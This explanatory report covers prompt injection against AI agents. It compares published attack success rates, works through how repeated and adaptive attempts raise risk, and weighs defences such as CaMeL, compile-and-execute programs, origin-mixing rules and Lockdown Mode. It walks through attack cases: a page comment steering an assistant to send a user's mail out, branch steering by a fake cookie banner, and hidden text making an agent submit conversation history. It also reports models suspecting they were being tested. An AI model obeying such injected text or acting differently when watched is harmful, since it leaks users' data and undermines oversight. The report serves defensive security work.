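Anthropic publishes prompt injection results in its system cards, the safety reports that accompany new models. The table collects figures for its 2026 models from VentureBeat, Digital Applied (2026) and The Space Lab's *Claude Opus 5 Just Crushed AI Prompt Injection Attacks* (2026), with one OpenAI model for comparison.

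| Model | Setting | Tries or cases | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Coding | 200 tries | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Graphical interface | 1 try | 17.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Graphical interface | 200 tries | 78.6%, or 57.1% with safeguards |
| Claude Fable 5 | Coding, adaptive attacker | 200 tries per scenario | 0.41% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Gray Swan benchmark | 1 try | 0.2% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Gray Swan benchmark | 15 tries | 2.0% |
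| GPT-5.6 Sol | Gray Swan benchmark | 15 tries | 20.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Browser | 129 scenarios | 3.7%, or 0% with safeguards |

No attacks succeeded against Opus 4.6 in one setting, but they usually did in another, so its coding result would be a poor guide to a browser agent's safety. The Gray Swan benchmark has 1,130 attacks in 28 scenarios, covering a mix of coding, tool use and graphical interfaces. The attacks appear to be a fixed collection, in which case the benchmark does not measure how well Opus 5 resists an attacker who revises payloads specifically for it.

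For its browser extension, Anthropic has described an adaptive attacker that tries and combines many techniques known to work. That attacker succeeded about 1% of the time against an earlier version of the extension, a rate the company treated as a meaningful risk, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots*. No attack succeeded against Opus 5 in 129 scenarios, which led to The Decoder's headline *Opus 5 may have solved browser based prompt injection*. If those scenarios were a random sample of attacks, the true success rate could still be as high as about 2.3%, at 95% confidence. The result is also for the whole product, including one classifier that checks what Claude reads and another that reviews risky actions.

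Less data is available for the other large developers. The figure for GPT-5.6 Sol comes from a comparison that Anthropic, a competitor of OpenAI, published. When Dziemian and colleagues replayed 2,679 successful attacks from their contest, 16% worked on Google's Gemini 3 Pro, 45% on Gemini 2.5 Pro and 2.5% on Claude Opus 4.5.

All three companies have released newer models since these tests. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, released in November 2026, and the related Mythos 5.2 suspected more often than any other recent Claude model that they were being tested, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). Anthropic says this makes their behaviour in real use harder to predict. If a model is more careful when it suspects a test, a low attack success rate in tests may understate the risk in real use.

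### From one try to a hundred

A small chance per try can become a large one if the attacker keeps trying. If each try succeeds with probability *p* and the tries are independent, the chance of at least one success in *k* tries is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

With *p* = 0.01 and *k* = 100, this is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%. We can use the published results to check whether real tries behave this way.

| Model and test | One try | Number of tries | Predicted if independent | Observed |
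|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5, Gray Swan | 4.7% | 10 | 38% | 33.6% |
| Opus 4.5, Gray Swan | 4.7% | 100 | 99% | 63% |
| Opus 4.6, graphical interface | 17.8% | 200 | Nearly 100% | 78.6% |
| Opus 5, Gray Swan | 0.2% | 15 | 3% | 2.0% |

In every row the attacker did worse than the formula predicts, because some targets are much harder than others. In an extreme case, an attack might always succeed in one scenario out of 100 and never in the other 99. The average success rate would be 1% per try, but 100 tries at one randomly chosen scenario would still have only a 1% chance of success, because retrying would not help in the other 99.

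The contest shows the same pattern. Claude Opus 4.5 faced about 12,000 attempts across 37 scenarios. If the attempts had been independent and evenly spread, a success rate of 0.5% would have led to at least one success in about 30 scenarios, but the contestants succeeded in 13.

The chance of success can also rise faster than the formula gives, because an adaptive attacker learns from earlier attempts. Sometimes the agent becomes less resistant over repeated attempts. In one case from *Harness Matters*, an agent filling in a job application at first refused to enter a credit card number. It failed to notice that it had already submitted the form and kept starting again. After several rounds, it decided that the number was necessary and entered it.

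A single payload on a web page can reach thousands of agents. If *N* agents read the page and each has a probability *p* of following the injected instructions, the expected number of victims is *N* × *p*, whether or not their outcomes are independent. But when all the agents run the same model, the payload may work on most of them or on almost none, so there could usually be no victims but occasionally a very large number.

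The attacker can also choose which payload to publish. When Dziemian and colleagues reran successful attacks on the same Claude and GPT models those attacks had originally beaten, at least half worked again. For Claude Opus 4.5, that is about 100 times the average success rate of 0.5% per attempt. A page with 10,000 readers would have 5,000 victims at a 50% success rate, compared with 50 at the average rate. The 50% rate is too high for a real page, because the reruns used the same conversation each time and real users ask for different things. But the average rate is also wrong, because it includes weak payloads that an attacker would have no reason to publish.

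### What counts as evidence

Developers and researchers disagree about how much an outsider must demonstrate. OpenAI declined Roesner and Kohlbrenner's report on Atlas because it did not include a complete attack. Many security researchers instead assume an injection will succeed, as *SPIDES* does, and study what the attacker could do next.

One reason to ask for a complete attack is that the model's resistance is part of the product's defence, so a demonstration that skips it leaves out a step the attacker has to get past. Another is that engineers can test a fix against a working attack. Evtimov and colleagues at Meta make similar demands of other researchers. They object to studies in which the attacker controls the whole page, because somebody who can add fields to a shop's checkout page can collect card numbers without hijacking an agent. They also object to treating an agent that merely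 prints a harmless phrase as evidence of an attack.

The case for assuming that an attack will succeed is that payloads change quickly. Nasr and colleagues argue that failing to break a defence in testing never proves it is robust. A company that waits for a complete attack before acting may also block only that payload and leave the route open to others, as Microsoft did with its first fix for Håkon Måløy's Word documents.

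The number of CVE identifiers is a poor measure of how many products are vulnerable, because researchers disagree about what to report. Syros and colleagues told the makers of Browser Use and Agent-E about their attacks and had received no response by June 10, 2026. They did not tell OpenAI or Alibaba, whose models they had used, because they regard injection as a known class of threat and not a flaw that merits a CVE identifier. Wu and colleagues' reports on email agents led to 16 CVE identifiers.

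The expected loss from an attack is the chance that the injection works multiplied by the average loss when it does. System cards and contests estimate the chance, while Roesner and Kohlbrenner's experiments show how large the loss could be. A developer can estimate the chance better than an outsider can, because it can run its own adaptive attackers against the product. The absence of a complete attack is therefore a fair reason to give a report lower priority, but a weak reason to reject it. Researchers also can't justify advice to avoid a browser altogether from an open route alone, because that advice depends on how often injections succeed against the browser, which an experiment that assumes success doesn't measure.

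## Which defences take something away from the attacker

Training, filters and warnings lower the chance that a model follows a payload. Isolation, reduced permissions and fixed plans remove something else the attacker needs, so the attack can fail even when the model follows the payload. The table sorts common defences by the condition they change.

| What the attack needs | Defences that make it less likely | Defences that remove it |
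|---|---|---|
| The payload reaches the model | Spam filters, injection classifiers | Reading only chosen sources |
| The model follows the payload | Training, warnings, marks around outside text | None known |
| Private data is in reach | Instructions to leave it alone | Logged-out browsing, a separate account |
| The agent can take the harmful action | A second model that reviews actions, approval prompts | Fixed plans, removed tools |
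| Data can get out | Classifiers for suspicious links | Cached pages, limits on where the agent may send |

Adaptive attackers have beaten most published defences that try to stop the model from following injected instructions, so designers increasingly try to take away the other things an attacker relies on.

An example shows where each of several designs stops the same attack. Suppose Dana asks an assistant with a browser and a mailbox to read a conference's web page and email the dates to her colleague Sam. An attacker has posted a comment on the page asking the assistant to collect Dana's recent mail and send it to an outside address. A well-trained model will probably ignore the comment. If it doesn't, training does nothing to limit the loss, and the attacker can get any email the assistant can find.

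### Separating the planner from the reader

In 2023 Willison proposed using two models, one to plan and one to read untrusted text. Debenedetti and colleagues built on this in 2025 with CaMeL, short for "Capabilities for Machine Learning". As *CaMeLoT* (2026) describes it, CaMeL works in five steps:

1. A planning model sees only the user's request and writes a short program in a restricted form of Python.
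2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and makes all the tool calls.
3. When the program needs a fact from untrusted text, the interpreter gives the text to a second, quarantined model, which has no tools.
4. The interpreter stores the answer with tags recording where it came from and who may read it.
5. Before each tool call, a policy checks the tool, its inputs and their tags, and allows or denies the call.

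Dana's program would fetch the page, use the quarantined model to extract the dates, and email them to Sam. The quarantined model might follow the attacker's comment, but the theft would fail because the model cannot search the mailbox and the program has no step that does. The attacker can still make the quarantined model return false dates. If the program accepts any text as "the dates", the attacker could also make the program send Sam a phishing message from Dana's address.

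The tags matter when the program handles private data. Suppose Dana asks the assistant to forward her hotel booking to the organiser, whose address is on the page. The program then needs to search her mail, and the comment could make the quarantined model return the attacker's address. Separating the models would not prevent this, but the tags show that the address came from an untrusted page. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) describes a similar case, in which an injection cannot change an email's subject or body. The recipient's address is still marked as untrusted because the quarantined model took it from someone else's text.

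A policy that refused all untrusted recipients would protect the booking, but it would also refuse the real organiser, so somebody has to write a more specific rule or ask Dana. A sandbox that only limits which services the assistant can use would not help. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) points out that if the sandbox permits outgoing mail, an injection can make the assistant send private data in a plausible email.

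According to *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025), CaMeL stopped nearly all the attacks in AgentDojo, a test with simulated tools, with little loss of performance on ordinary tasks. AgentDojo's tools have clear names and effects, such as sending an email. An agent that operates a screen has only clicks and keystrokes, and it normally has to look at the screen before choosing its next action.

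*CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) adapts CaMeL to such agents by having the planner write branches for everything it predicts might appear. The program uses a quarantined model to check whether, for example, a cookie banner is visible, and follows the matching branch. These programs averaged 213 lines and about 40 branches, compared with 52 lines and 4 branches in AgentDojo.

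The paper reports that its design retains up to 57% of the performance of frontier models, counting a task as completed if any of five attempts succeeded. On the same 109 tasks, with Claude Sonnet 4.5 operating the screen, a single attempt succeeded 28% of the time. A user who cannot tell which of five attempts succeeded would get something closer to the lower figure.

Foerster and colleagues also found an attack that still works, which they call branch steering. An attacker places an advert that looks like a cookie banner. When the program reaches its step for closing cookie banners, the agent clicks the advert and lands on the attacker's site. The attacker has added no step to the program. CaMeL's policies are hard to apply here, because the position of a click on the screen doesn't show what the click will do. Foerster and colleagues tried checking the page's code and consulting a second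 model, but attacks got past both. In Dana's case, the attacker still could not add a search of her mailbox, but might redirect a step already in the program.

### Compiling the task before reading the page

Piet and colleagues want to avoid clicks altogether. In their compile-and-execute design, each website has a trusted interface of named functions for actions such as searching a catalogue or adding a product to the cart. An AI agent acts as the compiler, writing a program from the user's request and the interface's documentation. It can revise the program and test it on made-up data, but it never sees live web content. An interpreter then runs the finished program, and nothing on a page can add a step to it.

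If the conference site has a function that returns its dates, no model has to read the page, so the attacker's comment never enters a model's context. If the dates appear only in prose, the program needs a quarantined model to extract them, and the attacker can influence the result, as in CaMeL.

Six annotators went through the 860 tasks in WebArena, a test collection for web agents, to estimate how often a program would need such a model. They judged that 699 tasks (81%) needed no model once the program was running, and that the other 161 needed one only to process data. None required the agent to make a new plan after reading a page. But Piet and colleagues did not run an agent on these tasks, and they assumed that every site had a complete, trusted interface. The real interface of WebArena's forum supports only 33% of its 129 tasks.

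A developer could fill such gaps by having an AI write the missing functions, but this reintroduces the risk of prompt injection. If the AI inspects live pages as it works, a comment on one of them could cause it to add a hidden action to a function, and every program that later used the function would include that action. Piet and colleagues therefore want people or automated checks to validate these functions before anyone relies on them.

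Fixed programs also handle unexpected situations poorly. If a user asks for "furnture", the program may search for the misspelled word, find nothing and stop, whereas an ordinary agent would notice and try again. Handing the failed task to an ordinary agent would make it vulnerable to injections again. Piet and colleagues suggest stopping with an error, recompiling the program without any page content, or continuing with the user's permission and fewer powers.

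A request such as "read my emails and complete all the action items" does not fit the design, because the emails determine what the program should do.

### Rules about which sites can mix

The Trail of Bits rule lets the agent keep choosing its actions as it reads. The browser keeps a list of the origins whose content has entered the conversation, and the rule has three cases.

| Origins in the context | Where the agent may send requests |
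|---|---|
| None | Anywhere |
| One | Only to that origin |
| Two or more | Nowhere |

Each file counts as a separate origin. A web search brings in text from many sites, so the agent may search only while the list is empty. The last row is strict because nobody can tell which of several sources influenced the model's output.

Once the assistant has read the conference page, it can contact only the conference site. It can't open Dana's webmail, so the theft fails, but it can't email Sam either. Dana would have to copy the dates into a new conversation.

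The rule still allows some theft. The agent can send whatever Dana typed earlier in the conversation to the conference site, where the site's owner could read it. An attacker who can only post a comment there might get the agent to post the information as a reply. The rule also doesn't prevent theft within a single site, as in the Instagram attack, or false answers.

A simpler measure from the same firm is to run the agent's tools in a separate browser without the user's cookies. This keeps private accounts on every site out of reach, but the agent can't do tasks that need those accounts unless the user logs in again.

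Google's design for Chrome is meant to allow tasks that span several sites. *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome* (Parker, 2025) describes two Agent Origin Sets for each task. The agent may read sites in the first set, and may read, click and type on sites in the second. When the planning model wants to visit a new site, a separate model decides whether the site is relevant to the task. That model does not see web content, so a payload could influence it only through what a hijacked planner proposes. Chrome also restricts model-generated URLs to known, public ones.

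If Dana had asked only for a summary of the conference page, the attack would fail when the agent tried to open her webmail, because that site would not be relevant to the task. But she asked it to email Sam, so Chrome would probably let the agent read and write in her webmail. The agent could then find the mail and send it without opening another site, so the origin sets would not stop the attack. Chrome would have to rely on its other checks: a model that compares each action with the user's goal, and a confirmation before sending.

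The published design is also stronger than Google's first version. Parker writes that the model will not see an iframe from a site outside the sets, but that the initial version tracks only the sites where the agent can act. That would explain why Roesner and Kohlbrenner found in early 2026 that Gemini in Chrome could read iframes from other sites.

### Outcome manipulation

None of these designs can guarantee that Dana's email contains the right dates. She asked the assistant to take them from the page, so text on the page must be able to affect the email. An attacker who wants her to miss the conference can put false dates on the page.

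A program can narrow that influence. If it accepts only a calendar date, the attacker can supply a wrong date but not a phishing message. In Piet and colleagues' example of shopping for headphones, ordinary code can compare each price with the user's $200 limit. An instruction in a review to ignore the budget then has no effect because no model reads it. A seller could still misstate the price or quality.

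Piet and colleagues call the remaining damage bounded because the attacker cannot add an action to the program. This limits the kinds of action the agent can take, but not the size of the loss. In their example, an agent is asked to approve a change to a project's code if the change is valid. An injection in the submitted code could make the quarantined model judge it valid, and the program would then approve it as planned. A company could lose more from that approval than from a stolen email.

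A website may have a legitimate reason to request information from a mailbox, as when an airline's site needs the booking reference from a confirmation email. A program that specifies this item in advance limits a malicious page to the booking reference, whereas one that retrieves whatever the page requests can expose a login code. Checking the format may not prevent this, since booking references and login codes can both be six characters long.

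### What current products restrict

OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) advised users of its browser to keep the agent logged out unless the task needed an account, or to log in only to particular sites. In logged-out mode, the attacker's comment can still mislead Dana's assistant, but the assistant has no open mailbox to steal from and cannot email Sam. OpenAI also recommended narrow requests, because a broad one such as "take whatever action is needed" makes it easier for hidden text to steer the agent. A narrow request leaves the agent's access unchanged, so it only makes an attack less likely to succeed.

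OpenAI's *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* (February 2026) announced a setting called Lockdown Mode and labels that mark some features of ChatGPT, Atlas and the coding agent Codex as "Elevated Risk". The labels warn users of a danger but don't remove it. Lockdown Mode switches off tools by a fixed rule, according to Help Net Security's *ChatGPT gets new security feature to fight prompt injection attacks* (2026), so the model cannot decide to use them. The setting reached personal accounts, including free ones, in June, according to Chowdhry's *OpenAI Introduces Lockdown Mode To Reduce Prompt Injection Data Exfiltration Risks* (2026). With it on, the attacker's comment could still reach the model, but the attacker would have fewer ways to extract Dana's mail.

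OpenAI says that ChatGPT's check on web addresses should stop an agent from quietly leaking a user's data through an address it opens. OpenAI does not promise that the page is truthful or free of harmful instructions. This specific promise is more useful to a designer than a general claim of protection, because the designer can tell which route the attacker has lost.

A browser maker could also block the agent from whole categories of site, such as banks. This would protect those accounts from every attack, but the agent could no longer help the user with them. Chrome instead asks the user for confirmation on a fixed list of sites that handle banking or medical information. It also asks before signing in with a saved password, which the model never sees. For purchases and messages, Parker writes only that the agent "will try to pause". The fixed list is more reliable than a classifier, which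 can miss an unusual action, because a listed site always triggers the question.

An approval prompt takes nothing from the attacker if the user clicks "yes", as most testers did in the Anthropic study.

### Whether a local model is safer

Running a model on the user's own computer keeps their data from going to an AI provider. This removes one danger, since attackers have obtained credentials from prompts that customers sent to providers. It does not prevent prompt injection, as Brave's *Indirect Prompt Injection remains a fundamental security challenge for AI* showed with two products in June 2026.

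Cotypist, an autocomplete program for Macs, runs its model entirely on the device. When Brave's researchers put instructions in a local document, Cotypist began to suggest false text and to show the user's credentials as suggestions. An attack on Mozilla's Tabstack, a cloud service that browses for AI agents, did more damage. When the researchers asked Tabstack to summarise a page, hidden text made it open the researchers' form, paste in the conversation history and submit it. Mozilla had fixed the flaw by June 1. Brave reports no success rates for either attack, so the comparison doesn't show how often they work.

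Cotypist did less harm because it cannot act by itself. Its suggestions enter the document only if the user presses Tab. Tabstack could open pages and submit forms without asking. If Dana's assistant ran on her laptop but could still search her mail and send messages, the attacker's comment would threaten the same emails. The attack might succeed more often, since Brave notes that local models are usually weaker and may be worse at recognising malicious instructions.

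### How sharp the line is

Whether a defence removes a capability from the attacker can depend on small details of its design. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (Dongol, 2026) tests this with computer-checked proofs about 25 small example agents. The proofs assume the worst case, in which the attacker chooses what text the model obeys and when.

Dongol compares each agent with a reference agent that has the same plan and restrictions but never obeys outside text. The agent is secure if an attacker who can use an injection to tell apart two possible values of the user's private data could also tell them apart by giving some input to the reference agent. For example, if an assistant already sends its user's calendar to anyone who requests a meeting, an injection that obtains the calendar reveals nothing extra, but one that obtains a password-reset code does.

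The table shows pairs of similar defences that get different verdicts.

| Defence | Version that leaks | Version that holds |
|---|---|---|
| Taking away the sending tool | After the agent reads the attacker's email | Before the agent reads it |
| User approval | The user approves one use of the tool | The user approves the exact message |
| A limit of one message | The injection can use it up first | The agent sends its planned message before reading |
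| Separate planning and reading models | Values carry no tags | Tags block private data from leaving |

Asking the user to approve one use of a tool does not stop an attacker, because the injected message can go out first and use up the approval. The user's own reply is then never sent. If the user approves the exact message instead, the agent can send nothing else, although an attacker who can time the replies might learn whether a secret matches the approved text.

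In Dongol's example, the tagged version blocks the legitimate reply along with the theft. It also leaks information if the attacker can see the requests it refuses. In another example, the program sends 1 or 0 depending on the quarantined model's answer. The tags allow both numbers because neither is private, but the choice between them can reveal something about the user's notes. CaMeL has a strict mode meant to close this gap, which Dongol leaves for future work.

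Marking outside text fails in these proofs because a worst-case model can ignore any marks. Marks therefore take nothing away from the attacker, though they may still help with real models.

Dongol's strongest general result is that an agent leaks nothing extra if, when it first reads untrusted text, it permanently loses every tool an injection could call. The result assumes each injection makes a single tool call. It does not cover damage without a leak, such as deleted files, or agents that choose each action after reading the latest page, as most browser agents do.

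Some defences use a fixed rule to enforce a decision that a model made. With Chrome's origin sets, for example, software enforces a list that a model helps to draw up. *The Cognitive Firewall* (Lan and Kaul, 2026) combines a local filter for hidden text, a model that looks for manipulation, and a guard that allows requests only to listed sites. The guard also blocks requests that change data if the user asked only for information. The local filter alone missed 86.9% of the attacks that relied on meaning, while the full system let through 0.88% of 1,000 samples. With an adaptive attacker, the rate fell to 0.67%. An adaptive attacker can reuse the original payloads, so the lower rate suggests that the adaptive test was weak. The guard is still valuable because its list of sites applies even when both earlier checks fail.

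How a developer implements a design also matters. *INFUSE* (2026), a test of indirect injection, adapted CaMeL's approach and the permission system Progent to agents that run shell commands, the text commands that control a computer. Neither adaptation measurably reduced the attack success rate across five models. With Progent, agents also completed 64 to 75% fewer ordinary tasks on three of the four models with results. The paper limits its conclusion to these adaptations. They probably didn't reduce attacks because one shell command can read, change or send almost anything, so a rule that permits the shell leaves the attacker most of what they need.

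### Can prompt injection be solved?

In December 2025, David C of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre wrote that prompt injection may never be totally mitigated in the way SQL injection can be. He added that if a system cannot tolerate the remaining risk, it may not be a good use for a language model. OpenAI wrote the same month that it expects the problem to persist, and that the nature of prompt injection makes deterministic guarantees "challenging". In March 2026, OpenAI reported that the most effective real attacks increasingly resemble social engineering.

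Supporters of system design reply that an assistant can be secure even if its model is not. Foerster and colleagues call it structurally impossible for an injection to add an action that the planner did not write. In *Building Browser Agents*, Vardanyan (2025) draws on a year of running a commercial browser agent to argue that even a 1% failure rate is unacceptable for an agent with access to banking and email. He recommends specialised tools with limits set in code. He founded a company that sells such an agent, so he has an interest in this conclusion, but he is right that a 1% failure rate is dangerous, because an attacker who tries often enough is likely to succeed.

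The two sides disagree less than it seems, since David C also recommends safeguards that do not depend on a model and cites CaMeL. He is right that nobody can promise a model will never follow instructions in a stranger's text, and Foerster and colleagues are right that a program without a mailbox step cannot search a mailbox. It remains unclear how much useful work an assistant can plan before it reads anything. Piet and colleagues' WebArena analysis suggests that it can plan a large share of the work for shopping and forums, if the sites cooperate. The share is probably smaller for email, where people often want an assistant to act on what a message says.

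David C quotes a rule from an online exchange between Willison and Baibhav Bista: a model's privileges should drop to those of whoever wrote the text it is processing. After reading the comment on the conference page, Dana's assistant would have only a stranger's privileges, so it could not read her mail. The Record reports that the rule's author acknowledged it would "massively limit the capabilities of AI agents". For example, the assistant could summarise a client's email proposing a meeting, but could not then check Dana's calendar and accept.
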